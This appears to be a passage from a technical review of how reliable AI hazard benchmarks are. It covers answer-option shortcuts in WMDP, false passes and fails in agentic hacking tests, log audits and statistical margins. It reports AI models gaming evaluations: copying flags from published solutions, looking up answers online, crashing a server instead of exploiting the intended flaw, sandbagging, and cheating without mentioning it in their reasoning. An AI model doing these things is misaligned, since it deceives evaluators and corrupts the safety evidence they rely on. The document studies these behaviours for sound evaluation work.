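Only 11% of WMDP's questions concern chemistry, and BenchBench-Protocol has a single task on chemical synthesis. Beam's developers used WMDP's chemistry questions as their only chemistry benchmark. For cyber security, they had 50 private hacking challenges, ten of which require a sustained attack, from reconnaissance to the steps after breaking in. None of the five automated tests in Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 concerns chemistry. Its chemistry evidence comes from three expert reviewers. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. MCNAIR criticised the reliance on only three experts and asked for automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks in causing catastrophic harm.

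The shortage is mainly in tests of ability. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 samples but measures how safely and responsibly a model handles hazardous chemical knowledge. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combines WMDP's chemistry questions with an expert-written set, but that set tests whether the model recognises when to refuse.

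The topics of WMDP's chemistry questions cover an attack quite well, ranging from procurement and synthesis to deployment. But the questions test only knowledge, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only one overall score for each model (62.4% for Beam). Scores by topic would show whether a model's knowledge is concentrated in one step, and the developers could calculate them without writing new questions.

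Neither Anthropic nor Beam's developers explain why chemistry gets less attention. Developers worried about catastrophe likely look at biology first because a pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas the harm from a chemical depends on how much an attacker makes and releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's risk framework, evaluates chemical and biological risks under one heading but focuses on biological agents. The supply of tests probably matters too. SecureBio built, or supplied human comparison scores for, nearly all of Beam's biology benchmarks, and chemistry seems to lack an equivalent organisation. Cyber tests are easier to produce because the whole task can run on a computer and software can check the result.

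### What expert agreement can establish

Experts can judge whether a question belongs to a step and whether its answer is correct. If nine out of ten specialists independently assign a question to the production step, their agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. Experts have a much harder time establishing that the list of steps is complete, because they can agree about every step on the list even when others are missing.

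Ackerman and colleagues' ten experts reacted to an outline the team had already written, then listed the tasks themselves. Their approval is useful, but it is not an independent check. A second panel could provide one by listing tasks without seeing the first panel's list. Suppose the first panel lists 100 tasks and the second lists 90, with 75 in common. The second panel found 75% of the first panel's tasks. If it found the same share of all tasks, there are 90 / 0.75 = 120 in total. The two lists together contain 115, so about five tasks are on neither list.

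This estimate assumes that the panels overlook different things. Experts who have studied the same past cases may miss the same tasks, and the true number of missing tasks could then be far higher than five. Hiring more experts of the same kind would not help much. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody on the project had planned or carried out a biological attack, so the team had to reason from past cases. Real attackers might find a route that no expert listed, and an AI model might suggest one. Ackerman and colleagues therefore want developers to combine benchmarks with red teaming, in which people look for ways to misuse the model.

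## Finding shortcuts in multiple-choice hazard questions

Experts who assign a question to a step in an attack read it together with its correct answer, so they can easily miss that someone who knows no biology could pick that answer out. A multiple-choice question always shows the correct answer among its options, and small differences in wording can reveal which one it is.

Length is the best-documented cue in WMDP. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, against about 25% if length were unrelated to correctness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% accuracy from always choosing the longest option. The figures may differ because the teams measured length or handled ties differently. Test writers probably create the pattern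 by qualifying the correct answer to make it indisputable and taking less care over the wrong ones. A program that only compares lengths would do about as well as gemma-2b-it, a small Google model that scored 44.0% when shown the questions.

The wording of an option can also give the answer away. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), words such as "always" originally appeared only in wrong options, and words such as "may" only in correct ones. In WMDP, the options "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct, and Gemma-2b-it tends to choose them regardless of the other options. It still chose "All of the above" when Farrell and colleagues moved that option to the top of the list, where it had no options above it to refer to.

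Sometimes the correct answer is the odd one out, so a model can pick it without seeing the question. One school science question asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, a Gemini model chose the engine because the other objects belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

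Answer position can also distort scores. *RippleBench* (2025) contains 352,961 questions that a program generated from the topics of WMDP's biology questions. The correct answer is B or C about 82% of the time, so always answering C would score 44%. Models also have position biases. After Farrell and colleagues applied an existing method for removing hazardous knowledge to gemma-2b-it, the model answered A to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. This kind of bias can push a score towards 25% and make a model look ignorant even if it has kept some of the knowledge.

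Shuffling the options guards against shortcuts based on their position, but not against those based on their wording, such as picking the longest option. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) credits a model with a question only if it is right in all four arrangements of the options, and treats this as a sign of understanding. But gemma-2b-it answered 172 WMDP biology questions correctly in all 24 possible orders, and for 39 of them it was still right in all 24 when the question was removed.

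A model can also infer the question from the answer options. If all four options describe what a viral enzyme might do, the question probably asks about the enzyme's role, and a model that knows the subject can then answer it. This shortcut lets the model answer without seeing the question, but it still requires some knowledge of virology.

### The choices-only test

An evaluator can look for these shortcuts by hiding the questions:

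1. Delete each question and keep its options and answer key.
2. Ask several capable models to choose the correct option anyway.
3. Compare their scores with the score from guessing, which is 25% with four options.
4. Mark the items that all the models answered correctly.
5. Score the model under evaluation on the full test, then again without the marked items.

O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions with three open models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the highest score, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

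All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, which is 32% of the test. They would all be right on about 20 questions if they guessed at random, and on about 179 if they had their actual scores but their successes were unrelated (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). The options for many of the 405 questions must therefore contain information that all three models can use.

Removing the 405 questions left 868, which O'Brien and colleagues call WMDP-Bio Robust. They then tested a 6.9-billion-parameter model they had trained on unfiltered text. It scored 52.79% on the full set, slightly less than Llama 3.3 had scored without seeing the questions, and 43.20% on the remaining 868.

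The drop of 9.6 points does not measure how much the model relied on shortcuts, because the 405 questions may also be easier than the rest. Removing easy questions lowers a score even if every correct answer came from knowledge.

The remaining 868 questions still contain shortcuts. The three models answered about 34%, 29% and 27% of them correctly without seeing the question text (each model's total minus the 405 questions that all three got right). O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models got it right, so a cue that only one or two of them used could remain.

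### Correcting for guessing

A raw score of 43.20% on a four-option test includes some lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and picks at random among $k$ options on the others. Its expected score $p$ is

$$p = K + \frac{1-K}{k}$$

and solving for $K$ gives the usual correction for guessing:

$$K = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

On these assumptions, the model knew the answers to about 37% of the full test, since (0.5279 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.37, and about 24% of the 868 remaining questions, since (0.4320 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.24.

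The formula assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or chooses each option equally often. Real models often fall between these cases. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of being right, and the formula gives it a third of a point on average. A model that has learned something false may choose the same wrong option every time, and the formula then subtracts points for lucky guesses the model didn't make.

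The correction also counts correct answers found through cues as knowledge. A program that always chose the longest option would score 46%, or 28% after the correction, without using any biology. If the 6.9-billion-parameter model had chosen the longest option whenever it lacked the knowledge to answer, the right baseline would be 46%. Its full score would then imply knowledge of only (0.5279 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 13% of the answers. Nobody knows how the model chose in those cases, so a score of 52.79% could mean quite different amounts of knowledge.

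### Whether a guessable question is a bad question

Some of the 405 questions may not be faulty. One is about what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does when influenza A viruses replicate. The correct option, that it copies the viral genome and makes viral messenger RNA, is the longest of the four. It also describes what a polymerase does and mentions a type of genome that influenza has. A model could use the option's length to choose it, or use textbook virology to recognise the subject, and the choices-only test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

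O'Brien and colleagues have better evidence, although they collected it for another purpose. They also trained models on text after filtering out documents about hazardous biology. If the shortcut questions required no biology, filtering should hardly have changed the scores on them. The table compares the unfiltered model with one trained on lightly filtered text.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Lightly filtered | Drop in points | Share of the score above 25% that was lost |
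|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 56.79% | 16.5 | 34% |
| 868 other questions | 43.20% | 33.87% | 9.3 | 51% |

The score on the shortcut questions fell by 16.5 points, far too much to be chance, so these questions draw on biology knowledge too. The difference between the two drops is less certain, because a gap of about seven points could partly be chance with sets of this size. Stronger filtering produced drops of 24.2 and 8.5 points, a difference in the same direction, but the published scores for that model are slightly inconsistent. Its results on the two sets imply 39.3% overall, not the reported 39.91%.

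In the last column, the lightly filtered model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance score on the shortcut questions but only half on the others, which supports the suspicion of shortcuts. Cues in the answer options could explain the difference, but so could general biology that the filter left in the training text. It would be wrong to call the 405 questions either sound or worthless.

Balepur and colleagues tested more directly how models answer without the question. They gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three general tests, with and without the question text. Every model scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the school science test. Reasoning before answering significantly improved scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when models saw only the options, and in 25 of 36 when they also saw the questions.

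They then classified the strategies in 180 written reasoning traces from the school science test. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. This evidence is suggestive, because a trace may not show how a model reached its answer. School science is also very different from virology troubleshooting.

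*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. Three models see only the answer options and try to choose the right answer and guess the missing question. Another model then compares the guess with the original. The tool flags a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and the guessed question does not match. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, none of them a hazard benchmark, removing the flagged questions left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

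The BenchMarker rule may be too lenient for WMDP. WMDP's options are often detailed and share a topic, so a model could easily guess the question and still choose the answer by length. A matching guess shows only that the model recognised the subject. An evaluator could learn more by giving both the filtered and the unfiltered model the options without the question. A higher score for the unfiltered model would suggest hazardous biology knowledge. Any success the two models shared could come from cues in the options or from general biology knowledge.

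If a model reconstructs a question from its answer options and then answers it from knowledge, its success supports the claim that it knows the fact. It is weaker support for the claim that the model could help a novice, because a novice with a failed experiment does not supply four possible explanations, one of them correct. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on questions with and without options, mostly in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view, and lucky guesses account for only part of that gap.

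### Removing or repairing the questions

Removing suspect items is the easiest remedy because it takes only a few model runs. In WMDP's biology section, this removed about a third of the questions, including many that draw on real knowledge. After removing items, evaluators should recheck the coverage table, because the removed questions may come disproportionately from one step of an attack.

The reduced set also goes out of date. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, found that removing the questions one model could guess left some that a stronger model could still guess. O'Brien and colleagues selected their 868 questions with models that are now well behind the frontier, so current models may find cues that the earlier ones missed. The legal study also found no sign of guessing from the options in one existing benchmark, LEXam, and attributed this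 to how the options were written, which suggests that careful writing can prevent the problem.

Rewriting the options keeps the questions but takes more work. In FormationEval, the correct answer was originally the longest in over 55% of questions. Expanding 136 wrong options reduced this to 43.2%, still well above the 25% expected by chance. FormationEval's developers argue that any remaining bias would help all models equally, so comparisons between them would still be valid. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models were better than others at exploiting the options without seeing the question, which makes that doubtful.

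New options can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, adds wrong options written by language models. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. When they asked three models to repair TruthfulQA questions, 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error. For a hazard benchmark, specialists would have to check every new option, and scores on the revised test would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

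Adding "none of the above" makes it harder to answer by elimination, if it is sometimes the correct answer. In Raman and colleagues' choices-only tests, it reduced the lead of reasoning models over other models from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But the reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, when it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated the task as a trick question, so adding the option can replace elimination with a bias towards "none of the above".

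Another approach hides the options from the model and scores them one at a time. The evaluator measures how probable the model finds each option as an answer to the question, adjusts for length and counts the most probable one as the model's choice:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_L$ are the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up the option. Dividing by $L$ keeps long options from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. The model cannot compare the options, so it cannot choose one for being the longest or the odd one out. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those that include "All of the above", which left 1,076.

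| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 without shortcut questions | 1,076 with options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

Llama 3.1 lost 26 points under separate scoring and fell behind Tulu-3, although it had scored higher than Tulu-3 on the other two measures. Some of the lost points probably reflected knowledge. A model might have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the test writer's phrasing of it, or it might need to compare two plausible answers to pick the right one. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack for closed models.

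Multiple-response questions with all-or-nothing marking, like those in the VCT, are hard to get right by blind guessing. Questions in the current VCT and in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test have four to ten statements. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right 1 time in 1,024.

This format gives no credit for partial knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get only 43% of eight-statement questions right. The format can also penalise models for misreading the instructions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined SecEval, a cyber security test in which 927 questions have several correct answers. Eight models each answered between 10% and 33% of these questions with a single letter and earned nothing for them, even when that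 letter was one of the correct ones. Some of the questions were worded as if they had only one answer, so the zeros are partly due to the test's wording.

Open-ended questions come closest to what a user would ask a model, because they don't include the correct answer. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 such questions. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, three language models graded each answer against an expert's explanation and marking criteria, and the majority decided the grade. Beam scored 37.9%, compared with a reference score of 14% for biologists with doctorates. But the question set is small, experts have to work on each set of criteria, and the graders can introduce errors.

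Not all existing multiple-choice questions can be converted to this format. Raman and colleagues kept about 63% of one collection of tests after removing questions that referred to their answer options or were incomplete sentences. Some of the remaining questions had answers that their software could not grade.

### Newer tests, chemistry and cyber security

There appear to be no published choices-only results for the VCT, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, or WMDP's chemistry and cyber sections, but developers still report scores on these tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, gives Meta's model 64.6% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 53%. If models could score 50% from the options alone, as they did in biology, and Meta's model used the same cues whenever it did not know an answer, the corrected figure would be 29%. The actual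 choices-only score for chemistry could be higher or lower than 50%.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) tests a method for removing knowledge from models and provides a little indirect evidence about WMDP's cyber questions. Retraining the model after the removal raised its accuracy on 21 of 28 cyber questions. The longest option was correct in 11 of those 21 (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). The researchers suspect that some of the apparent recovery was guessing. This is a plausible worry about WMDP's cyber section, but 28 questions are too few to establish how common the problem is.

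One of their examples also shows a limit of the choices-only test. The question asks what a setting called "max_len" does in a software-testing tool, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. The setting's name gives away the answer, but the choices-only test cannot detect this because it hides the question. An evaluator would have to find such items by reading them or by testing people who do not know the subject.

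A model could still use shortcuts on the VCT, despite its multiple-response format. It might select a statement because it is true in general, or reject one because it contains "always", regardless of the experiment described in the question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a participant with internet search but no AI help took a similar approach to the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focusing on the answers rather than the scenario and trying to eliminate the wrong ones.

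Anyone with access to the VCT could easily check for shortcuts in the statements by giving a model the statements without the scenario. If Mythos 5.1 scored close to zero, its 0.58 on the full test could hardly be due to the statements alone. If it scored 0.30, it would have beaten the experts' average of 0.221 without knowing which experiment had failed, and the comparison with experts would be much weaker evidence of troubleshooting ability.

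## Checking how a model reached its pass or fail

A model can pass a hazard test without the ability it tests, by using cues in the answer options or, in a hacking challenge, by finding the flag on a website. It might also fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, such as a missing program. A result therefore supports a conclusion about the model's ability only if having or lacking that ability caused the result. Evidence about how the model reached the result can show whether it did.

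| Result | The tested ability, or its lack, explains the result | Something else explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | True pass: an agent breaks into a vulnerable server and reads the flag there | False pass: an agent cannot reach the server and copies the flag from a published solution |
| Fail | True fail: a model with working tools and enough time cannot work out why a virology experiment failed | False fail: a model refuses a virology question, so its knowledge never comes into play |

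A false pass is weak evidence for or against a model's ability, because an agent that copied the flag might also have been able to break in. A refusal is also weak evidence, because the model may or may not have known the answer. Validity depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, as the US standards agency NIST points out. Whether the model meant to cheat is a separate question.

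### Solved challenges that did not need the skill

Agentic tasks leave a record of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its commands and its tools' replies. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues analysed records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 hacking challenges from four public collections, including Cybench. Their software put each agent's steps in order and found where the flag first appeared. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then separately judged whether the agent had really attacked the target before that point. In 127 cases the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, and people decided where it had come from.

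The agents recovered the flag in 1,056 attempts. The Claude judge classified 72.9% of these as following an observed attack. In another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning and a person confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. This share ranged from 8.6% in the CTFTiny collection to 31.0% in Cybench.

In 151 of the roughly 171 unsupported passes, the challenge was faulty because its target exposed the flag without an attack. Only 17 involved a remembered or looked-up answer. Removing the faulty challenges would not fully solve the problem. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 5.1% never had a supported solution, but 33.2% had supported solutions in some attempts and unsupported ones in others, so the same challenge can be a fair test of one model but not of another.

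Counting only observed attacks lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points, and the new ranking of the six models correlated only 0.60 with the old one. This rule is probably too strict, because it also excludes the confirmed derivations, in which a model worked out the flag by reasoning, and a cryptography challenge can be meant to test that skill.

The two judges gave similar overall results, but Milner and colleagues report no statistic for how often they agreed on the same record. They do report a check by security researchers, who judged 92 records without seeing the software's verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the passes that the software had called genuine and 86.7% of those it had called undemonstrated. These percentages fit 72 out of 77 and 13 out of 15. Raw agreement looks high whenever most records fall into one category, so raters usually report Cohen's kappa,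 which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the software and the researchers had each assigned their verdicts at random while keeping their own totals. They agreed on 85 of 92 records, so $p_o$ is 0.924. The software called 77 records genuine and the researchers called 74 genuine, so $p_e$ is 0.705 and kappa is about 0.74, which is good but not perfect agreement. If the researchers were right in all seven disagreements, the share of unsupported passes would be nearer 19% than 16.2%, but seven records are too few for a firm correction.

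Simpler checks did not separate passes with an observed attack from unsupported passes. A program that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag marked 28.2% of the first group and 29.0% of the second. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or can reveal an exposed flag by luck, depending on what came before it.

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, found a different kind of false pass in its own tests in 2025. GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success.

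Whether such a shortcut counts as a success depends on what the pass is used to claim. Some people would count it, since real attackers also take shortcuts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reply that a test has to predict how an agent would behave elsewhere, not just record one success. GPT-4o's pass is some evidence that it can disrupt a poorly protected server, but not that it can exploit the flaw. A flag copied from a published solution does not show even that, because real targets have no published solution containing a flag.

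### Memorised and leaked answers

A model can find the answers during a test or learn them in training, and evaluators need different checks for each. If it finds them during a test, the record of the run usually shows it. CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up Cybench solutions online in three cases and o3 in one, and that a configuration file the agents could access contained another flag. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, went to the organisers' public code repository and read the flag in their explanation of the solution. Evaluators can prevent much of this by restricting internet access.

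Memorised answers are harder to spot because the record can look normal. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it had to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. The memorisation was evident in this run, but it might not have been if the model had first run a few plausible commands.

The problem appears to be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering one question from a public test, some of them wrote out the next questions in order, with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including a typo in the original. These examples come from general tests of science, mathematics and programming, but WMDP and Cybench are also public.

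Removing exact copies of the questions from the training data is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can still point to the answer. Keeping the test private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) finds that this addresses only one of at least five kinds of contamination.

Evaluators can also check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on old and new items. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of hacking skills, includes 208 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and 83 others. It sorts the tasks by whether each vulnerability became public before or after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model that does much better on the older ones may be remembering them. But the older ones may just be easier, so the evidence of memorization is stronger if models with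 later cutoffs do not show the same gap on the same items.

### Fails that do not show inability

Refusal is a simple cause of false fails, but it can go unnoticed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) examined 6,390 records from nine models on 71 hacking challenges. One model had refused in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting an apology in place of the flag, and the grader had marked these attempts as ordinary failures. If a model refused 30% of its attempts and solved 35% overall, it would have solved 50% of the attempts it did not refuse. Even 50% might overstate the model's ability, because the refused challenges could have been harder than the rest. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve challenges it had never attempted.

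Other models tried for a while and then gave up, asked the user for help or declared the task impossible. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, found that searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals on Cybench. They instead sorted the records into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. They later widened indirect refusal to include models that abandon a challenge by calling it unsolvable. This catches more evasion, but a model that really cannot find a solution may also call the challenge unsolvable, and its failure would then be counted as a refusal.

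The answer format also changes how often models refuse, as Epifantsev and colleagues found, so a score can mix willingness with knowledge.

Weak elicitation can make a model fail a task it is able to do, even when it doesn't refuse. The model may run out of time or money, or work badly with the software that passes its commands to the tools. Milner and colleagues counted an attempt as failed once it had cost $3, so some of those failures may have been passes with a $4 limit. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes scores as typically lower bounds on ability, since a motivated user could get more out of the model. This matters most when a developer wants to use a low score to rule out risk. Readers can seldom judge how much effort went into elicitation, because only 13% of the documents coded for *Benchmark Contamination* reported an elicitation budget.

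Broken tools and faulty tasks can change scores greatly. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-Bench, a customer-service test. The score was the share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models had averaged under 2% on the removed tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6). Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every model failed, so they were likely to find faults that lowered scores. Milner and colleagues examined how agents had obtained flags, so their corrections could only lower scores. An audit has to check both passes and fails so that the choice of which results to read doesn't determine whether scores rise or fall.

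A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Clinical psychologists test for faked memory loss by checking whether a patient scores worse than chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who is guessing should get about 25 right and has about a one in a thousand chance of getting 12 or fewer. A patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

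The method has not carried over well to AI. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Such a preference can look like ignorance, as in Farrell and colleagues' tests on WMDP. Shuffling the options can reveal the preference, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate a truly ignorant model's score and spread of answers.

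Odd behaviour does not prove sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) allowed models in its detection exercise to have harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that could set off false alarms.

### Auditing a sample of records

Few evaluators can read every record, but a sample is often enough to show whether a score needs correcting. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Before anyone reads a record, write down the categories and the rule for rescoring. The categories can be the four cells of the table above plus "cannot tell", with a cause for every false result.
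2. Draw random samples of passes and fails separately, covering all models and types of task. Very short successes and attempts that hit a limit deserve a look as well, but leave them out of the estimate, because they are not typical.
3. Give two raters the task, its intended solution and the full record. Hide the model's name, the other rater's codes and the verdict of any automated judge.
4. Calculate kappa before the raters discuss their codes. If it is low, rewrite the categories and code a fresh sample.
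5. Have a third expert settle the disagreements, apply the rescoring rule and publish both the original and the corrected score.

Preparing the intended solution for reviewers is worth the effort. CAISI found that its automated reviewers raised far fewer false alarms about hacking challenges when they had the intended solution, because challenge designers hide flags in many different ways.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that human raters can reach good agreement, with a mean kappa of 0.78. The study divided hacking challenges into checkpoints, such as recovering a password. Two of four raters marked each of 60 records without knowing which model had produced it. Early records took the raters several hours each, and later ones took less than an hour. The best automated judge had a kappa of 0.72 against the human raters. But every judge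 that worked from one model's summaries of the records had a negative kappa, meaning that it agreed with the human raters less than chance would predict. Evaluators should therefore check an automated judge against human raters before relying on it.

High agreement depends on categories that other people can apply. For *Benchmark Contamination*, two outside coders followed a fixed manual and reached kappas between 0.00 and 0.35, while a single coder who repeated the work reached 0.84. Many of the disagreements between the two outside coders were about whether a category applied. It is easier to judge whether an agent recovered a password than whether it actually used the tested skill, so a hazard audit should break the skill into observable steps where possible.

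The rule for rescoring false results can affect the score more than the coding does. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 attempts (60%), and the audit finds that 20% of the passes and 25% of the fails are false. That leaves about 96 true passes, 60 true fails and 44 attempts that provide little evidence. Counting all 44 as failures gives 48%, dropping them gives 62%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The best remedy is to fix the faults and rerun those attempts. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report the range.

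METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, met an extreme version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing such results could make the model look far more or less capable.

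### How far to trust written reasoning

Raters will be tempted to rely on the model's written reasoning because it is much easier to follow than hundreds of commands. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) examined hacking tests for out-of-bounds or forbidden shortcuts. Every model attempted some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

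The models often did not mention the shortcut in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classified as cheating. Asking the models afterwards helped little, since they did not reliably admit what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time. An explanation that mentions no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a pass was genuine.

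Incriminating reasoning is better evidence, but it does not prove that the model acted on it. Some of AISI's models considered a shortcut but decided against it. Kirgis and colleagues mention a test in which o3 thought about underperforming and then answered honestly. A rater who finds such a passage should check the commands that follow.

A model's reasoning is most useful when someone can redo it. The 115 derived flags that Milner and colleagues accepted had steps that a person could verify, whereas DeepSeek's remark that the challenge was well known gave no steps to check. A correct derivation shows that the model can produce one, but it does not prove that the model used it to get the answer.

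This is a bigger limitation for tests such as the VCT and WMDP, where the model runs no commands and its explanation may be the only record of how it chose an answer. An evaluator can learn more by changing the question. If Mythos 5.1 blames a failed virology experiment on the storage temperature, the evaluator can correct only the temperature in the description and see whether the model gives the same diagnosis.

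## Measuring the precision of small, secret test sets

Even if every pass and fail on a hazard test is genuine, the score depends on which questions the test makers happened to write. A second set of equally good virology questions would give a somewhat different result. This error is large in hazard tests because the tests are short, since specialists have to write and check each question. Many test makers also keep their questions secret, so outsiders have trouble estimating the error or finding other faults.

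### Margins of error for real tests

Suppose that a model would answer a share $p$ of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and that a test contains $n$ of them. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score and this true rate:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate $p$. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they calculate the standard error from the observed score and report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. The table gives this margin for a model that scores 50%, where it is widest.

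| Test | Questions or challenges | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 39 | ±16 points |
| ProtocolQA | 82 | ±11 points |
| VCT, text-only questions | 101 | ±10 points |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | ±5 points |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | ±3 points |

A margin of ±5 points takes about 384 questions (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²), and halving that margin would take four times as many.

Reports can differ on how many questions a test has. For the text-only part of the VCT, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 101 questions and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 107. Both counts can be correct, because Meta's report dates from May 2026 and Beam's developers used a new release from July. The margin is nearly the same with 107 questions (±9.5 points), but the two reports' scores come from different sets of questions. For ProtocolQA, Meta counts 82 questions, while OpenAI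 converted 108 to an open-ended format. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a page from a public library of AI tests, describes the public version of the parent benchmark as slightly smaller than the private original. Meta may therefore have used the public questions and OpenAI the full set.

If an evaluator has only the total scores of two models, the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty about the difference:

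$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

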